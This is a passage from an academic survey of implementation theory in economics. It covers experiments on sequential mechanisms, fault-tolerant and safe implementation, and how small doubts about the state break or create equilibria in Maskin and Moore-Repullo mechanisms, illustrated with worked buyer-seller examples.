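Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the two versions. Matching on *b* throughout paid 200 points and matching on *a*, the planner's choice, paid 100. There were 10 pieces and a fine of 50. In the sequential version, the second player moves last. By choosing *b* on that move, she could gain at most 20 points and would certainly be fined 50, so she chooses *a*. The first player foresees this and chooses *a* on his last turn, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the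 first of the twenty.

Business undergraduates played 17 rounds against changing opponents, 14 of them for money, in five sessions of each version. Both mechanisms did badly:

| Games with the planner's outcome | One-shot | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| First paid round | 0 of 43 | 3 of 44 |
| Last round | 30% | 18% |
| All paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Worst and best session | 0% and 37% | 0% and 31% |

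The sequential version did slightly worse on most measures, but sessions varied so much that few of the differences mean anything statistically. The clearest was in the share of *a* choices over the last seven rounds, and even that reached only the 10% level. There is no support here for the idea that taking turns makes the reasoning easier. (Experiments on Moore and Repullo's own mechanism, which has far fewer stages, came later.)

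The students understood the fine. In the one-shot version, 95% of sequences began with *a*, and in the sequential version 98% of the second player's sequences ended with it. Both choices take a single step of reasoning. Each further step was worth at least as much, 30 points or 30 cents, to a player who expected her opponent to switch at the same place. People seem to have lacked confidence that their opponent would keep going. Katok and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as evidence of irrational behaviour.

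They did find movement towards the prediction, which Sefton and Yavaş had not found in their first experiment. The students began with three or four *a*'s on average and were choosing mostly *a* by the end. The higher stakes may be part of the reason. But in two of the five one-shot sessions, no game in the last seven rounds ended with the planner's outcome, so experience cannot be relied on to lead players to it.

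Maskin's older mechanism did better in the laboratory, in a setting that required much less reasoning. In *An Experiment on Nash Implementation*, Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (1998) put students in Barcelona into groups of three, with three possible states and three outcomes. Nobody can play a contest in unlimited integers, so each player picked 1, 2 or 3 and the sum determined the winner. The groups reached the desired outcome in 68% of games.

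In every state, the rule gave one player her favourite outcome, another his second choice and the third her least favourite. Players due to get their favourite reported the state truthfully 93% of the time, and those due to get their least favourite did so only 23% of the time. In equilibrium, a player in that last position loses nothing by lying, so her margin is zero and the mechanism relies on exact play to keep her honest. Cabrales and colleagues also tested a version that fined a lone dissenter 100 or 200 pesetas if the mechanism did not recognise the objection, in a game that paid between 500 and 1,500. This modest margin raised truthful reporting in the last position from 23% to 45%, still less than half, and the groups reached the desired outcome in 80% of games.

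### Players who may do anything

In all these experiments, players departed systematically from the theory. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, asked what a planner can achieve if some players are "faulty" and may do anything. The planner and the other players know that at most *k* players are faulty, but not which ones, exactly how many, or how they will behave.

The equilibrium concept has to be correspondingly strict. In a *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium*, each player's move is a best response when the others make their equilibrium moves, and it remains a best response if up to *k* of the others do something else. In symbols, a combination of moves *m*\* has this property in state θ if

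*u<sub>i</sub>*(*g*(*m<sub>i</sub>*\*, *m<sub>D</sub>*, *m*\*<sub>rest</sub>), θ) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*g*(*m<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>D</sub>*, *m*\*<sub>rest</sub>), θ)

for every player *i*, every move *m<sub>i</sub>* open to her, every group *D* of at most *k* other players and everything *m<sub>D</sub>* that the group might do. Here *g* gives the outcome of each combination of moves. If *k* is zero, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *k* covers all the other players, each player must have a move that is best whatever anyone does. Eliaz also requires the outcome to stay within what the rule prescribes when up to *k* players deviate.

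A social choice function that can meet this standard must satisfy *k-monotonicity*. Suppose the function picks *x* in state θ but not in state θ′. Then there must be an alternative *y* and a group of at least *k* + 1 players, all of whom like *x* at least as much as *y* in θ, and at least one of whom prefers *y* to *x* in θ′.

The number *k* + 1 comes from the following argument. The moves that lead to *x* in θ must no longer be an equilibrium in θ′, so in θ′ somebody gains by abandoning them, perhaps while others are misbehaving, and gets some outcome *y*. The outcome stays *x* if no more than *k* players abandon their moves, so reaching *y* takes *k* + 1 departures. In θ, any one of those *k* + 1 players could return to her equilibrium move, leaving *k* departures and restoring *x*. That move is best for her whatever *k* others do, so in θ she cannot prefer *y* to *x*.

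With payments, this condition is little more demanding than Maskin's, which needs only one player whose ranking changes. If one player's ranking of *x* and some other outcome changes between the states, the designer can attach heavy fines for *k* other players to that other outcome. Those players will then like it less than *x* in θ, and the first player is unaffected because she cares only about her own payment. With large enough fines, any Maskin monotonic social choice function is therefore also *k*-monotonic. The rule that charged a buyer 14 or 10 according to quality still fails because it is not Maskin monotonic.

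Eliaz's main theorem is that *k*-monotonicity and no veto power are sufficient if there are at least three players and

*k* < *n*/2 − 1.

Under this limit, the players who follow the equilibrium remain a strict majority even if *k* faulty players and one honest objector abandon it. The theorem thus allows for one faulty player among five and three among ten, but none among fewer than five. It therefore does not cover faulty play in the two-party contracts that Moore and Repullo, and later Maskin and Tirole, had in mind.

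Fault tolerance also protects against a different failure from the one in the 1,000-report example. It allows for a few faulty players who may act in any way, even out of spite, and so can do far more damage than players who settle for a nearly best action. But everyone else must play an exact best response, so the theorem offers no protection if all the players are slightly careless at once.

Later work varied the assumptions. *Direct Implementation* shows that a simple mechanism in which players only make reports can implement any social choice function in fault-tolerant equilibrium if players have a small preference for honesty. Doghmi and Ziad extended the concept to exchange economies with incomplete information, provided that the other players could work out anything one player knows by pooling what they know.

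### Limiting the damage

Eliaz required the outcome to remain fully desirable when a few players deviate. *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta 2025), which had circulated as a working paper since 2022, requires only that it remain acceptable. For each state θ, the planner specifies a set *A*(θ) of acceptable outcomes, which includes the desired one. A mechanism is safe if every Nash equilibrium gives a desired outcome and any deviation from it by up to *k* players gives an acceptable one. The planner might choose *A*(θ) to allow for mistakes, or to exclude penalties too harsh for any court or parliament to carry out.

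Moore and Repullo's mechanism for the buyer and seller shows why a planner might care about mistakes. If quality is low and the seller challenges by mistake, the buyer refuses the item and each of them pays a third party 9, for a total loss of 18 over an item worth 10. The standard theory does not count this loss because the outcome never occurs in equilibrium.

The planner needs threats and rewards to make people reveal the state, but the state determines which threats and rewards are acceptable. Gavan and Penta illustrate this with three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. A competition authority can keep the status quo, open the markets, or let the third firm go bankrupt and have the other two share its market and its debts. It wants to open the markets if demand in the third country is high and keep the status quo if demand is low. When demand is high, all three firms prefer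 the status quo to open markets, so they would agree to report low demand. Only the bankruptcy option could tempt one of them to report high demand instead. But if one dissenting report can trigger the bankruptcy, it can also do so when demand really is low, and the authority could not defend the bankruptcy politically in that case. The authority therefore has to keep the status quo when demand is high as well.

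The general condition, *comonotonicity*, adapts Maskin's. For a social choice function *f*, it requires that

*f(θ) = a* and *L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ) ∩ A(θ) ⊆ L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ′)* for every player *i* together imply *f(θ′) = a* and *A(θ) ⊆ A(θ′)*.

We now compare *a* only with acceptable outcomes when checking whether it has fallen in a player's ranking. When fewer outcomes are acceptable, it is harder to find one that would make a player object, and the rule can vary less with the state. The part about *f* is necessary for any safe mechanism, and the part about *A* is necessary if *A* is the tightest standard a mechanism can meet. With at least three players and an adapted no-veto condition, the two parts together are sufficient for any *k* below *n*/2.

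If only the desired outcome is acceptable in some state, the rule must choose the same outcome in every state. Gavan and Penta also prove that if players might rank the outcomes in any order, and there are at least as many players as outcomes, no mechanism can guarantee that a deviation won't leave someone with her worst outcome. This holds for any theory of how people play, not just Nash equilibrium.

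Money takes many problems out of that category, because everyone is known to want more of it. Gavan and Penta study players who consume two private goods, one of which could be money, and whose types differ in how much of one good they would give up for the other. With at least three players, the planner can safely implement any social choice function that avoids the extremes of what is feasible, even if only outcomes very close to the desired one are acceptable. This works because a small change in a player's bundle is enough to separate two types, so the planner does not need large fines. The sale at 14 or 10 does not qualify, because it has only two players and because the buyer always gets the whole item, so the designer cannot offer him slightly more of it to find out what it is worth to him.

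The two approaches overlap less than their aims suggest. Gavan and Penta give a three-player example in which a rule that offers several acceptable choices is implementable with one faulty player but not in ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the equilibrium concept used with faulty players is stricter and rules out a bad outcome that Nash equilibrium allows. A safe mechanism, by contrast, always implements the rule in Nash equilibrium as well, and one that is safe against three deviators is also safe against two. *Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) extends the analysis to players who randomize.

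## 1989 to 2012: small doubts and one-shot mechanisms

Eliaz, and later Gavan and Penta, let players misbehave but assumed that everyone knows the state. But misbehavior and uncertainty about the state are closely related, because a player who is slightly unsure of the state but acts as if she were certain may choose an action slightly worse than her best one.

### Almost common knowledge

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, made this link precise. An event is *common p-belief* if each player assigns it probability at least *p*, each assigns probability at least *p* to all of them doing so, and so on without end. When *p* = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

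Monderer and Samet found a way to check for common *p*-belief without going through an endless list of beliefs one by one. An event *F* is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*. An event *E* is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event *F* has happened and, whenever *F* happens, everyone assigns *E* a probability of at least *p*.

Suppose the Kramers' house is equally likely to be sound or damp, and Ted's and Joanna's signals are each wrong 1 time in 100, independently. If both see "sound", each is 99% sure that the house is sound and just over 98% sure that the other saw "sound" too. So the event that both saw "sound" is 0.98-evident, and whenever it happens, it is common 0.98-belief that the house is sound.

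Now suppose that the true state is very likely to be common *p*-belief, with *p* close to 1. Any Nash equilibrium of the full-information game then has a counterpart in the perturbed game in which everyone's strategy is nearly best. To see why, let the players follow the original equilibrium whenever they have these beliefs, and respond optimally otherwise. A player who follows it assigns a probability of at most 1 − *p* to being wrong about the state, and at most 1 − *p* to anyone else departing from the equilibrium. If neither has happened, she cannot do better. If *B* is the most she could gain by switching in the remaining cases, following the equilibrium costs her at most

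2(1 − *p*)*B*.

With *p* at 0.98 and *B* at $100,000, that is $4,000. It shrinks to nothing as *p* approaches 1.

An equilibrium is *strict* if every player would lose something by switching to any other action. If the smallest such loss is *m*, following the equilibrium is still exactly optimal in the perturbed game when

[1 − 2(1 − *p*)]*m* > 2(1 − *p*)*B*.

A positive margin therefore protects an equilibrium, whether good or bad, against both small doubts and near-best play. If some player's margin is zero, the calculation guarantees only that the player's strategy is nearly best.

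Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, extended this line of work to any equilibrium of a game that may already have incomplete information, and to any sequence of perturbations. There is always a matching sequence of ε-equilibria that converges to the original equilibrium, if we measure each player's loss before she receives her signal. If beliefs converge in a strong enough sense, almost every player is also within ε of her best after seeing her signal. So a perturbation may seem to eliminate an equilibrium only because we assume that players pursue even the smallest gains.

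The honest equilibrium of the two-price game for the house shows how much timing matters. Suppose that Ted always knows the state and that Joanna's signal is wrong 1 time in 100. Under honest play, Joanna refuses a price of 100 if she saw "damp". When she sees that signal, there is a 1% chance that the house is sound and that Ted will ask for 100, in which case refusing costs her $90,000. Her expected loss is only $900. But if Ted asks for 100, she knows that her signal was wrong and that refusing will cost her the full $90,000. Honest play is therefore close to her best choice when she receives her signal, but not once Ted has asked for 100. One-shot mechanisms avoid this problem because nobody learns anything between receiving a signal and moving.

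### Dominated moves under small doubts

One-shot mechanisms that rely on players avoiding weakly dominated moves have a different weakness. With strict preferences and at least three players, Palfrey and Srivastava's approach can implement any social choice function that satisfies no veto power, even if the function is not monotonic. Moore and Repullo had doubted the assumption that players avoid such moves, but Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, accepted it and asked what happens if players are very slightly unsure of the state.

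Their example, which comes from Jackson and Srivastava, has two players, two states θ and θ′, and three outcomes. The planner wants *a* in state θ and *c* in state θ′. These payoffs are illustrative, but they follow the rankings in the example:

| Outcome | Player 1, either state | Player 2, state θ | Player 2, state θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 2 | 0 | 1 |

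The rule is not monotonic. Player 1's ranking is the same in both states, and *a* is player 2's favourite in both, so *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking when the state changes to θ′. Nevertheless, this mechanism implements the rule if players avoid dominated moves. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *a* | *a* |
| **Bottom** | *b* | *c* |

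In state θ, the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives *a*. In state θ′, Top and Left is still an equilibrium, but so is Bottom and Right, which gives *c*. Player 2 now prefers *c* to *b*, so Right is never worse for him than Left and is better if player 1 chooses Bottom. Left is therefore weakly dominated, and once it is ruled out, the only remaining equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which the planner wants.

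Now suppose player 2's signal is wrong 1 time in 100 when the true state is θ, and all other signals are correct. If the two states are equally likely and player 2 sees θ′, he is about 99% sure that the state is θ′. But player 1 might choose Top in state θ′ and Bottom in state θ. Against that strategy, player 2's choice makes no difference in state θ′, but in state θ Left gives him *b* and Right gives him *c*, and he prefers *b* in that state. Left is no longer dominated, because it is better than Right against this strategy.

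With Left available again, there is an undominated equilibrium in which player 1 always chooses Top and player 2 always chooses Left. Player 1 would get *b* by switching to Bottom, and player 2 gets *a* whatever he does. The outcome in state θ′ is *a*, however rarely player 2's signal is wrong. The equilibrium the planner wants also remains, so the mechanism still partially implements the rule.

For the bad equilibrium to exist, it is enough that player 2 can't rule out player 1 choosing Bottom in state θ, even if he doesn't expect it. Near-best play brings back the same equilibrium even with full information, because player 2 loses nothing by choosing Left when player 1 chooses Top.

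Chung and Ely proved that no mechanism avoids the problem. By Maskin's argument, if a rule isn't monotonic, the equilibrium messages for one state are also a Nash equilibrium in a second state, where they lead to the wrong outcome. The planner can exclude this equilibrium only if some player's message is dominated in the second state. But that message is not dominated in the first state, so each alternative does worse there against some behaviour by the others. If there is a tiny chance that the player is in the first state when her signal indicates the second, her message is no longer dominated. This perturbation changes only what players know. Aghion and colleagues later proved a corresponding result for mechanisms with a sequence of moves.

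The theorem assumes *hedonic* preferences, meaning that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. This assumption fits many settings with payments. For example, a taxpayer may always care about the public project and her own tax but never about what others pay. The assumption excludes a buyer who is indifferent between buying at 10 and going without when quality is low, but prefers to buy when it is high. In their application to contracts, Chung and Ely therefore allow only discrete payments, so that such ties would be a coincidence.

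In that application, an agent's effort determines how profitable a business is for its owner. Both observe the profits, but a court cannot verify them. Like Moore and Repullo's business partners, the owner becomes more willing to take risks as she gets richer, so her choices between gambles can reveal her profits. With full information, a one-shot mechanism can therefore implement the ideal contract if the players avoid dominated moves. But the ideal contract specifies sure payments, and an owner who prefers a gamble to a sure payment when profits are low also prefers it when they are high. A monotonic rule must then set the same payments in both cases, which leaves the agent no reward for effort. The damaging doubt is natural here, since the agent knows how hard he worked and the owner may suspect that he knows slightly more than she does about her profits. This objection to contracts based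 on unverifiable facts doesn't depend on renegotiation.

This depends on players being unsure of their own preferences. Under a private-value perturbation, a dominated move remains dominated, because the player ranks the outcomes the same way whatever the others know. Player 2 in the example would know that he prefers *c* to *b* and would never have a reason to choose Left. Chung and Ely suggest that this milder test suits an exchange of ordinary goods, while the stronger one suits contracts about the results of people's past actions.

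For monotonic rules, they also show that slightly stronger versions of Maskin's two conditions are sufficient if there are at least three players and the designer can always find something that a given player likes less than the desired outcome. The stronger monotonicity condition requires some player to have a strict preference in one state and the opposite strict preference in the other. Every monotonic rule meets this condition when players can transfer money in any amount, because the designer can break a tie by taking a little money away.

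The mechanism punishes anyone who departs from a truthful consensus with an outcome she strictly dislikes, whereas under Maskin's mechanism she might have been indifferent. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, and it remains an equilibrium under small doubts. Because the mechanism has only finitely many possible outcomes, Chung and Ely can show that small doubts do not bring back the bad equilibria either. But it still settles conflicting reports with a contest in which agents name whole numbers.

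### One good equilibrium at every nearby type

Whereas Chung and Ely wanted every equilibrium to be good, Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, asked for only one good equilibrium but required it to change smoothly with beliefs. They describe each player by a *type*, which specifies what she believes about the state (her first-order belief), about the others' beliefs (her second-order belief), and so on. The designer uses a baseline model with a limited set of types but suspects that the true types may be slightly different.

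A mechanism *continuously implements* a rule *f* if every larger model that contains the baseline types has an equilibrium with two properties. The baseline types don't randomize, and

if *t<sub>n</sub>* → *t*, then *g*(*σ*(*t<sub>n</sub>*)) → *f*(*t*),

where *t* is any combination of baseline types, *t<sub>n</sub>* is a sequence of combinations that approaches it, *σ* gives the players' messages and *g* the resulting outcome.

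Everything depends on what "approaches" means. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, compare two measures. Let *d<sub>k</sub>* be the distance between two types' beliefs at level *k*. The measure that Oury and Tercieux use is

Σ 2<sup>−*k*</sup> *d<sub>k</sub>*,

in which a disagreement at level 20 counts for less than a millionth of its size. The other measure takes the largest *d<sub>k</sub>* over all levels, so two types are close only if they nearly agree at every level.

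Under Oury and Tercieux's measure, requiring one good equilibrium is almost as demanding as requiring every equilibrium to be good. A rule that passes the test must be Maskin monotonic, as Pei and Strulovici (2024) summarise the result in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*.

Chen and colleagues show what goes wrong with an example that involves payments, adapted with small changes from a working-paper version of Oury and Tercieux's article. One of two players values an object at 50 and the other values it at 30. They are almost certain to agree on who values it more, and the designer wants to give it to that player for free. In one mechanism, each player names who should get the object. If they name the same player, that player gets it. Otherwise, nobody gets it and both pay 40.

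Honesty is a strict equilibrium of this mechanism. But suppose that player 2 is the one who values the object at 50, and consider the following chain of beliefs, in which everybody is sure of their own value:

1. Player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2 values the object at only 30 and believes player 1 to be the rightful owner. She expects him to name her, so she names herself, because naming him would cost her 40.
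2. Player 2 knows both values but thinks that player 1 has the beliefs in step 1. He expects her to name herself, so he names her too, because he would rather get nothing than pay 40.
3. Player 1 knows both values but thinks that player 2 has the beliefs in step 2. She expects him to name her, so she names herself.

We can continue this chain indefinitely. A hundred steps along, both players know who should have the object, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, yet both name player 1. By Oury and Tercieux's measure, these types are extremely close to the baseline types, who would name player 2, so the mechanism fails the test. The chain starts from honest behaviour, since in step 1 player 1 expects player 2 to report truthfully what she thinks he believes.

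The same reasoning explains why only monotonic rules can pass the test. If a rule is not monotonic, a chain of this kind can lead types very close to those in some state θ′ to send the messages for another state θ, which produces the wrong outcome.

### The tie to rationalizable play

A message is *rationalizable* if it survives repeated deletion. In each round, we delete every message that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining messages, and we stop when no more can be deleted. Rationalizability is a weaker requirement than equilibrium because the players need not guess each other's behaviour correctly. A rule is implementable in rationalizable strategies if every combination of surviving messages gives the desired outcome.

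Oury and Tercieux show that a finite mechanism can continuously implement a rule if and only if a finite mechanism can implement it in rationalizable strategies. Rationalizable implementation implies continuous implementation because a small change in beliefs never makes a new message rationalizable in a finite mechanism. If all of a type's rationalizable messages give the right outcome, those of nearby types do too, and players send only rationalizable messages in any equilibrium.

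The other direction uses the chain of beliefs behind a rationalizable message. Such a message is a best response to some belief about the others, whose messages are best responses to further beliefs, and so on. Oury and Tercieux build a type that holds these beliefs but matches the baseline type through as many levels as they like. This type might be indifferent between the message and another one, so they allow messages to carry small costs and make the type think that this message may cost slightly less. The type must then send the message in every equilibrium that treats the baseline types in the same way. Since the outcome has to be close to the desired one for such types too, every rationalizable message must lead to the desired outcome.

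A better mechanism can stop the chain in the example. Chen and colleagues give each player three messages: "Mine", "His" and "Mine+". This table shows the payoffs, with player 1's first, when player 1 is the one who values the object at 50:

| Player 1 ↓ / Player 2 → | Mine | His | Mine+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mine** | −40, −40 | 50, 0 | −40, −5 |
| **His** | 0, 30 | −40, −40 | −35, 0 |
| **Mine+** | 15, −40 | 0, −35 | −30, −50 |

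"Mine+" gives player 1 at least 5 more than "His" in every column, so she never gives the object away. Once player 2 can count on this, his best message is "His". Player 1 then says "Mine" and gets the object free.

The new message tests a player's value for the object. If both players claim it and only one says "Mine+", that player gets it for 35, which is worth paying if the object is worth 50 to them but not if it is worth 30. Each step of the elimination rules out a choice that would lose the player at least 5, so the mechanism withstands both small doubts and players who ignore losses below 5. Under Chen and colleagues' condition, the steps hold in the baseline model if the players' types disagree at most about 1 time in 21.

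The first mechanism is still useful if types must be close at every level of belief. Chen and colleagues show that any rule for which honesty is a strict equilibrium then passes the test without extra messages. This matches the calculation for common *p*-belief. In the direct mechanism for the object, the smallest loss from lying is 40 and nobody can gain more than 90 by switching, so honesty is safe if the state is common 0.85-belief. The long chains never satisfy this condition, because at some level someone is quite wrong about what someone else believes.

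Which kind of closeness matters depends on what the designer knows about the players. Chen and colleagues consider a government auctioning a licence to drill for oil to two companies, each of which has tested the ground in a limited number of places. The winner pays the other company's bid. If each company suspects that its rival made fewer tests than the law allows, beliefs remain close at every level and the auction works as planned. If a company may have broken the law and made more, the number of tests has no upper limit and the doubts can form a long chain. The auction then fails the stronger test, because it also has an equilibrium in which one company always bids the minimum and the other the maximum.

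Oury and Tercieux's test may therefore be too severe for many purposes, since it requires good behaviour even from types who are very unlikely to exist. Pei and Strulovici prefer to judge a perturbation by how probable the unusual types are before the signals arrive. The chain also assumes that players reason about each other's behaviour through any number of steps, but the students in Sefton and Yavaş's experiment seemed to stop after about four. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) cites a finding by de Clippel and colleagues that continuity adds much less difficulty for the designer if players reason through only a fixed number of steps.

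### Later work on rationalizable implementation

Economists have since worked out more exactly what rationalizable implementation requires. Novikov's condition is a strict version of Maskin monotonicity. Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, in *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation*, replace this with *iterative monotonicity*, which they prove is necessary and sufficient with two or more players. They returned to the two-player case, the important one for contracts, in *Two-player rationalizable implementation* (2025).

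Other work drops the baseline model and requires a mechanism to succeed whatever the players believe about each other. Kunimoto and Saran (2024), in *Robust implementation in rationalizable strategies in general mechanisms*, show that a condition called *weak robust monotonicity* amounts to two more intuitive requirements. One is a partly strict form of ex post incentive compatibility, meaning that a player who expects the others to be honest would not regret being honest after learning everything they know. The other is a reversal of preferences that exposes lies. They apply both requirements to settings with quasi-linear utility.

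In an earlier version, Kunimoto and Saran (2020) found that robust implementation is possible for more rules under rationalizable play than under equilibrium, even though rationalizable play allows more behaviour. A designer who relies on equilibrium has to make sure that one exists for every possible set of beliefs, and this is more restrictive than having to control the extra behaviour.

Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2025), in *Rationalizable Incentives*, let the rule accept a set of outcomes, such as all the efficient ones. The incentive condition they find necessary is then much weaker than the usual requirement that honesty be a best response when others are honest.

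Monotonicity is also no longer required if players slightly prefer honesty. In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013), two players report the state, and the first player's report determines the outcome. If the reports differ, the first player pays a fine. The second player's report has no effect on her own outcome, so even a tiny preference for honesty makes the truth her best report whatever the other does. The first player then tells the truth to avoid the fine. This argument takes only two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated moves, so, as Kartik and colleagues point out, a small amount of incomplete information introduces no bad outcomes.

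Their mechanism can implement the sale at 14 or 10, which is not monotonic. The buyer's report sets the price, and he pays a fine of 5 to a third party if the seller's report differs from his. But the seller's only incentive to report truthfully is her preference for honesty. If she ignores a loss as small as the one she suffers from lying, and would like to hurt the buyer, she can report "high" when quality is low. A buyer who expects this loses 5 by reporting "low" and 4 by reporting "high", so he reports "high" and pays 14 for an item worth 10.

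## 2009 to 2012: small doubts and sequential mechanisms

Players in a sequential mechanism learn from each other's moves, so a doubt that hardly matters when they receive their signals can become decisive after another player has moved. *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem* (Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden, 2009) showed that very small doubts can eliminate honest play in Moore and Repullo's mechanism. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information: The Case of Subgame Perfection* (Kunimoto and Tercieux, 2009) showed that small doubts can also create a bad equilibrium, and that almost every sequential mechanism for a non-monotonic rule has this weakness. The five economists combined their work in Aghion et al. (2012).

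Their main example is the sale at 14 or 10. If the seller challenges a "low" announcement instead of accepting 10, the buyer pays a fine of 9. The buyer then either buys at 6, which leaves the seller with 15, or refuses and has an even chance of getting the item, which leaves her with −9.

When the buyer is unsure of the quality, his choice after a challenge depends on *v*, the average value he expects. Buying leaves him with *v* − 15 and refusing with *v*/2 − 9, so he buys only if *v* is above 12, which requires him to think high quality more likely than low.

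### Why the buyer starts to lie

Suppose that each player now sees a signal, "high" or "low", instead of the quality itself. Aghion and colleagues first consider the following probabilities for each pair of signals, where δ is a small number:

| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | If quality is high | If quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | 1 − δ − δ² | δ²/2 |
| high, low | δ | δ²/2 |
| low, high | δ²/2 | δ |
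| low, low | δ²/2 | 1 − δ − δ² |

If δ is 1/100, the seller's signal is wrong about 1 time in 100 and the buyer's 1 time in 10,000. In this example, the two qualities are equally likely.

Could the buyer always announce his signal honestly in equilibrium? Consider a seller who has seen "high" and hears him announce "low". If he is honest, he must have seen "low". When the signals conflict in this way, the probability that quality is high is

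(δ²/2) / (δ²/2 + δ) ≈ δ/2,

or about 1 in 200. The seller therefore trusts the buyer's announcement over her own signal. She also knows that a buyer who saw "low" would refuse the item at 6 and leave her with −9, so she accepts the 10. But a buyer who saw "high" can work this out too. He announces "low", pays 10 for an item that is almost certainly worth 14, and nobody challenges him. So there is no pure equilibrium in which the buyer is honest, however small δ is.

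The same happens if the buyer knows the quality for certain, since the seller then has even more reason to believe an honest announcement. As in the house example, the expected cost of the seller's plan depends on when it is assessed. A plan to challenge whenever she has seen "high" and hears "low" costs her only 0.19 on average before an honest buyer speaks, but 19 once he has said "low".

### Do mixed strategies help?

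Aghion and colleagues show that the players cannot randomize in a way that brings them closer and closer to honest play as δ shrinks if both have to approach their behaviour under full information.

If they did, the seller would almost always challenge a lie about a high-quality item. The buyer would then get about 0 from honesty whatever he saw, while lying would give him about −1 if he saw "high" and −4 if he saw "low". Players randomize only between moves they find equally good, so the buyer would always be honest. But the seller would then believe him and never challenge, which contradicts the assumption that she almost always does.

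This argument covers the seller's behaviour as well as the buyer's, and the outcome can be nearly right without it. Suppose that a seller who sees "high" and hears "low" challenges about four times in five. A buyer who saw "high" can then expect

4/5 × (−1) + 1/5 × 4 = 0

from lying, the same as from honesty, so he is willing to lie now and then. With δ at 1/100, let him do so about 4% of the time. Since honest buyers rarely contradict the seller's signal, the probability that she is facing a liar when this happens is 19/24. A challenge brings her

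19/24 × 15 − 5/24 × 9 = 10,

which is also what she gets by accepting. Neither of them can do better, so this is an equilibrium. The buyer's lies become rarer in proportion to δ, and he almost always pays the right price.

Aghion and colleagues focus on honest play because telling the truth is easy to understand, and because implementation theory has mostly dealt with pure strategies. The mixed equilibrium is demanding for the players because the buyer has to match his rate of lying to the seller's rate of error, although he gains nothing by doing so.

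### The general mechanism with money

Aghion and colleagues extend these arguments to Moore and Repullo's general mechanism for two players with quasi-linear utility and finitely many possible preferences. They assume that each player's signal is much more accurate about his or her own preferences than about the other player's.

A second player who believes that the first is honest then never challenges him. The mechanism works as if the designer had simply asked both players for their preferences and taken their word for it. Honesty is safe under those conditions only if the rule is *strategy-proof*, which means that

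*u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(θ<sub>*i*</sub>, θ<sub>*j*</sub>), θ<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(θ′<sub>*i*</sub>, θ<sub>*j*</sub>), θ<sub>*i*</sub>)

for each player *i* with true preferences θ<sub>*i*</sub>, every false report θ′<sub>*i*</sub> and all preferences θ<sub>*j*</sub> of the other player. The sale at 14 or 10 fails this test because a buyer with a high-quality item would rather pay 10.

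Theorem 1 of the article covers any rule that is not strategy-proof but that the mechanism implements under full information. Whatever weights the designer's complete-information prior puts on the states, there are priors arbitrarily close to it under which no pure equilibrium has both players reporting their own preferences truthfully. If players are never indifferent between two outcomes that the rule might choose, every strategy-proof rule is also Maskin monotonic, so the theorem applies to every non-monotonic rule that the mechanism implements under full information.

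Theorem 2 allows mixed strategies and applies to every rule that the mechanism implements, strategy-proof or not. There are again priors arbitrarily close to complete information under which no sequence of sequential equilibria approaches honest play by both players in both halves of the mechanism. Honest play is a demanding standard here because it covers the second player's report about the first player's preferences. If she trusts him, she repeats his announcement and ignores her own signal, so she is not reporting honestly. This need not do any harm, because under a strategy-proof rule the first player has no reason to lie even if he knows that nobody will challenge him.

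### How a bad equilibrium appears

The buyer's occasional lies might not trouble a designer who could be sure that every equilibrium gave nearly the right price. Aghion and colleagues use a second pattern of signals to show that the designer cannot be sure of this:

| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | If quality is high | If quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | 1 − δ² | δ² |
| high, low | δ²/3 | δ/2 |
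| low, high | δ²/3 | δ/2 |
| low, low | δ²/3 | 1 − δ − δ² |

Mistakes are much more common when quality is low, so if the two signals conflict, quality is almost certainly low. If δ is 1/100 and the two qualities are equally likely, the probability of high quality after conflicting signals is less than 1%.

In the bad equilibrium, the buyer announces "low" whatever he has seen, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the item at 6 if she did. To check that nobody wants to do anything else, we start from the last decision and work backwards:

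| Player | Belief at this point | Planned move | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged buyer, either signal | quality is almost certainly low | refuse: about −4 | buy at 6: about −5 |
| Seller, either signal | a challenged buyer will refuse | accept: 10 | challenge: −9 |
| Buyer who saw "high" | 99.5% sure that quality is high | "low": about 4 | "high": about 0 |
| Buyer who saw "low" | almost sure that quality is low | "low": about 0 | "high": about −4 |

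The buyer therefore pays 10 for every item, including the half that are worth 14. Making δ smaller does not bring the price closer to the right one.

The equilibrium depends on the belief in the first row. A buyer who saw "high" is at first 99.5% sure that quality is high, but becomes convinced that it is low if the seller challenges. In a sequential equilibrium, his belief after the challenge must be the limit of what he would infer if players made rare mistakes. Suppose that a seller who saw "low" challenges by mistake once in a million times, and one who saw "high" does so once in a trillion times. A buyer who saw "high" initially thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the seller saw "low", but after a challenge he is more than 99.9% sure that she did. He concludes that their signals conflict, and therefore that quality is low.

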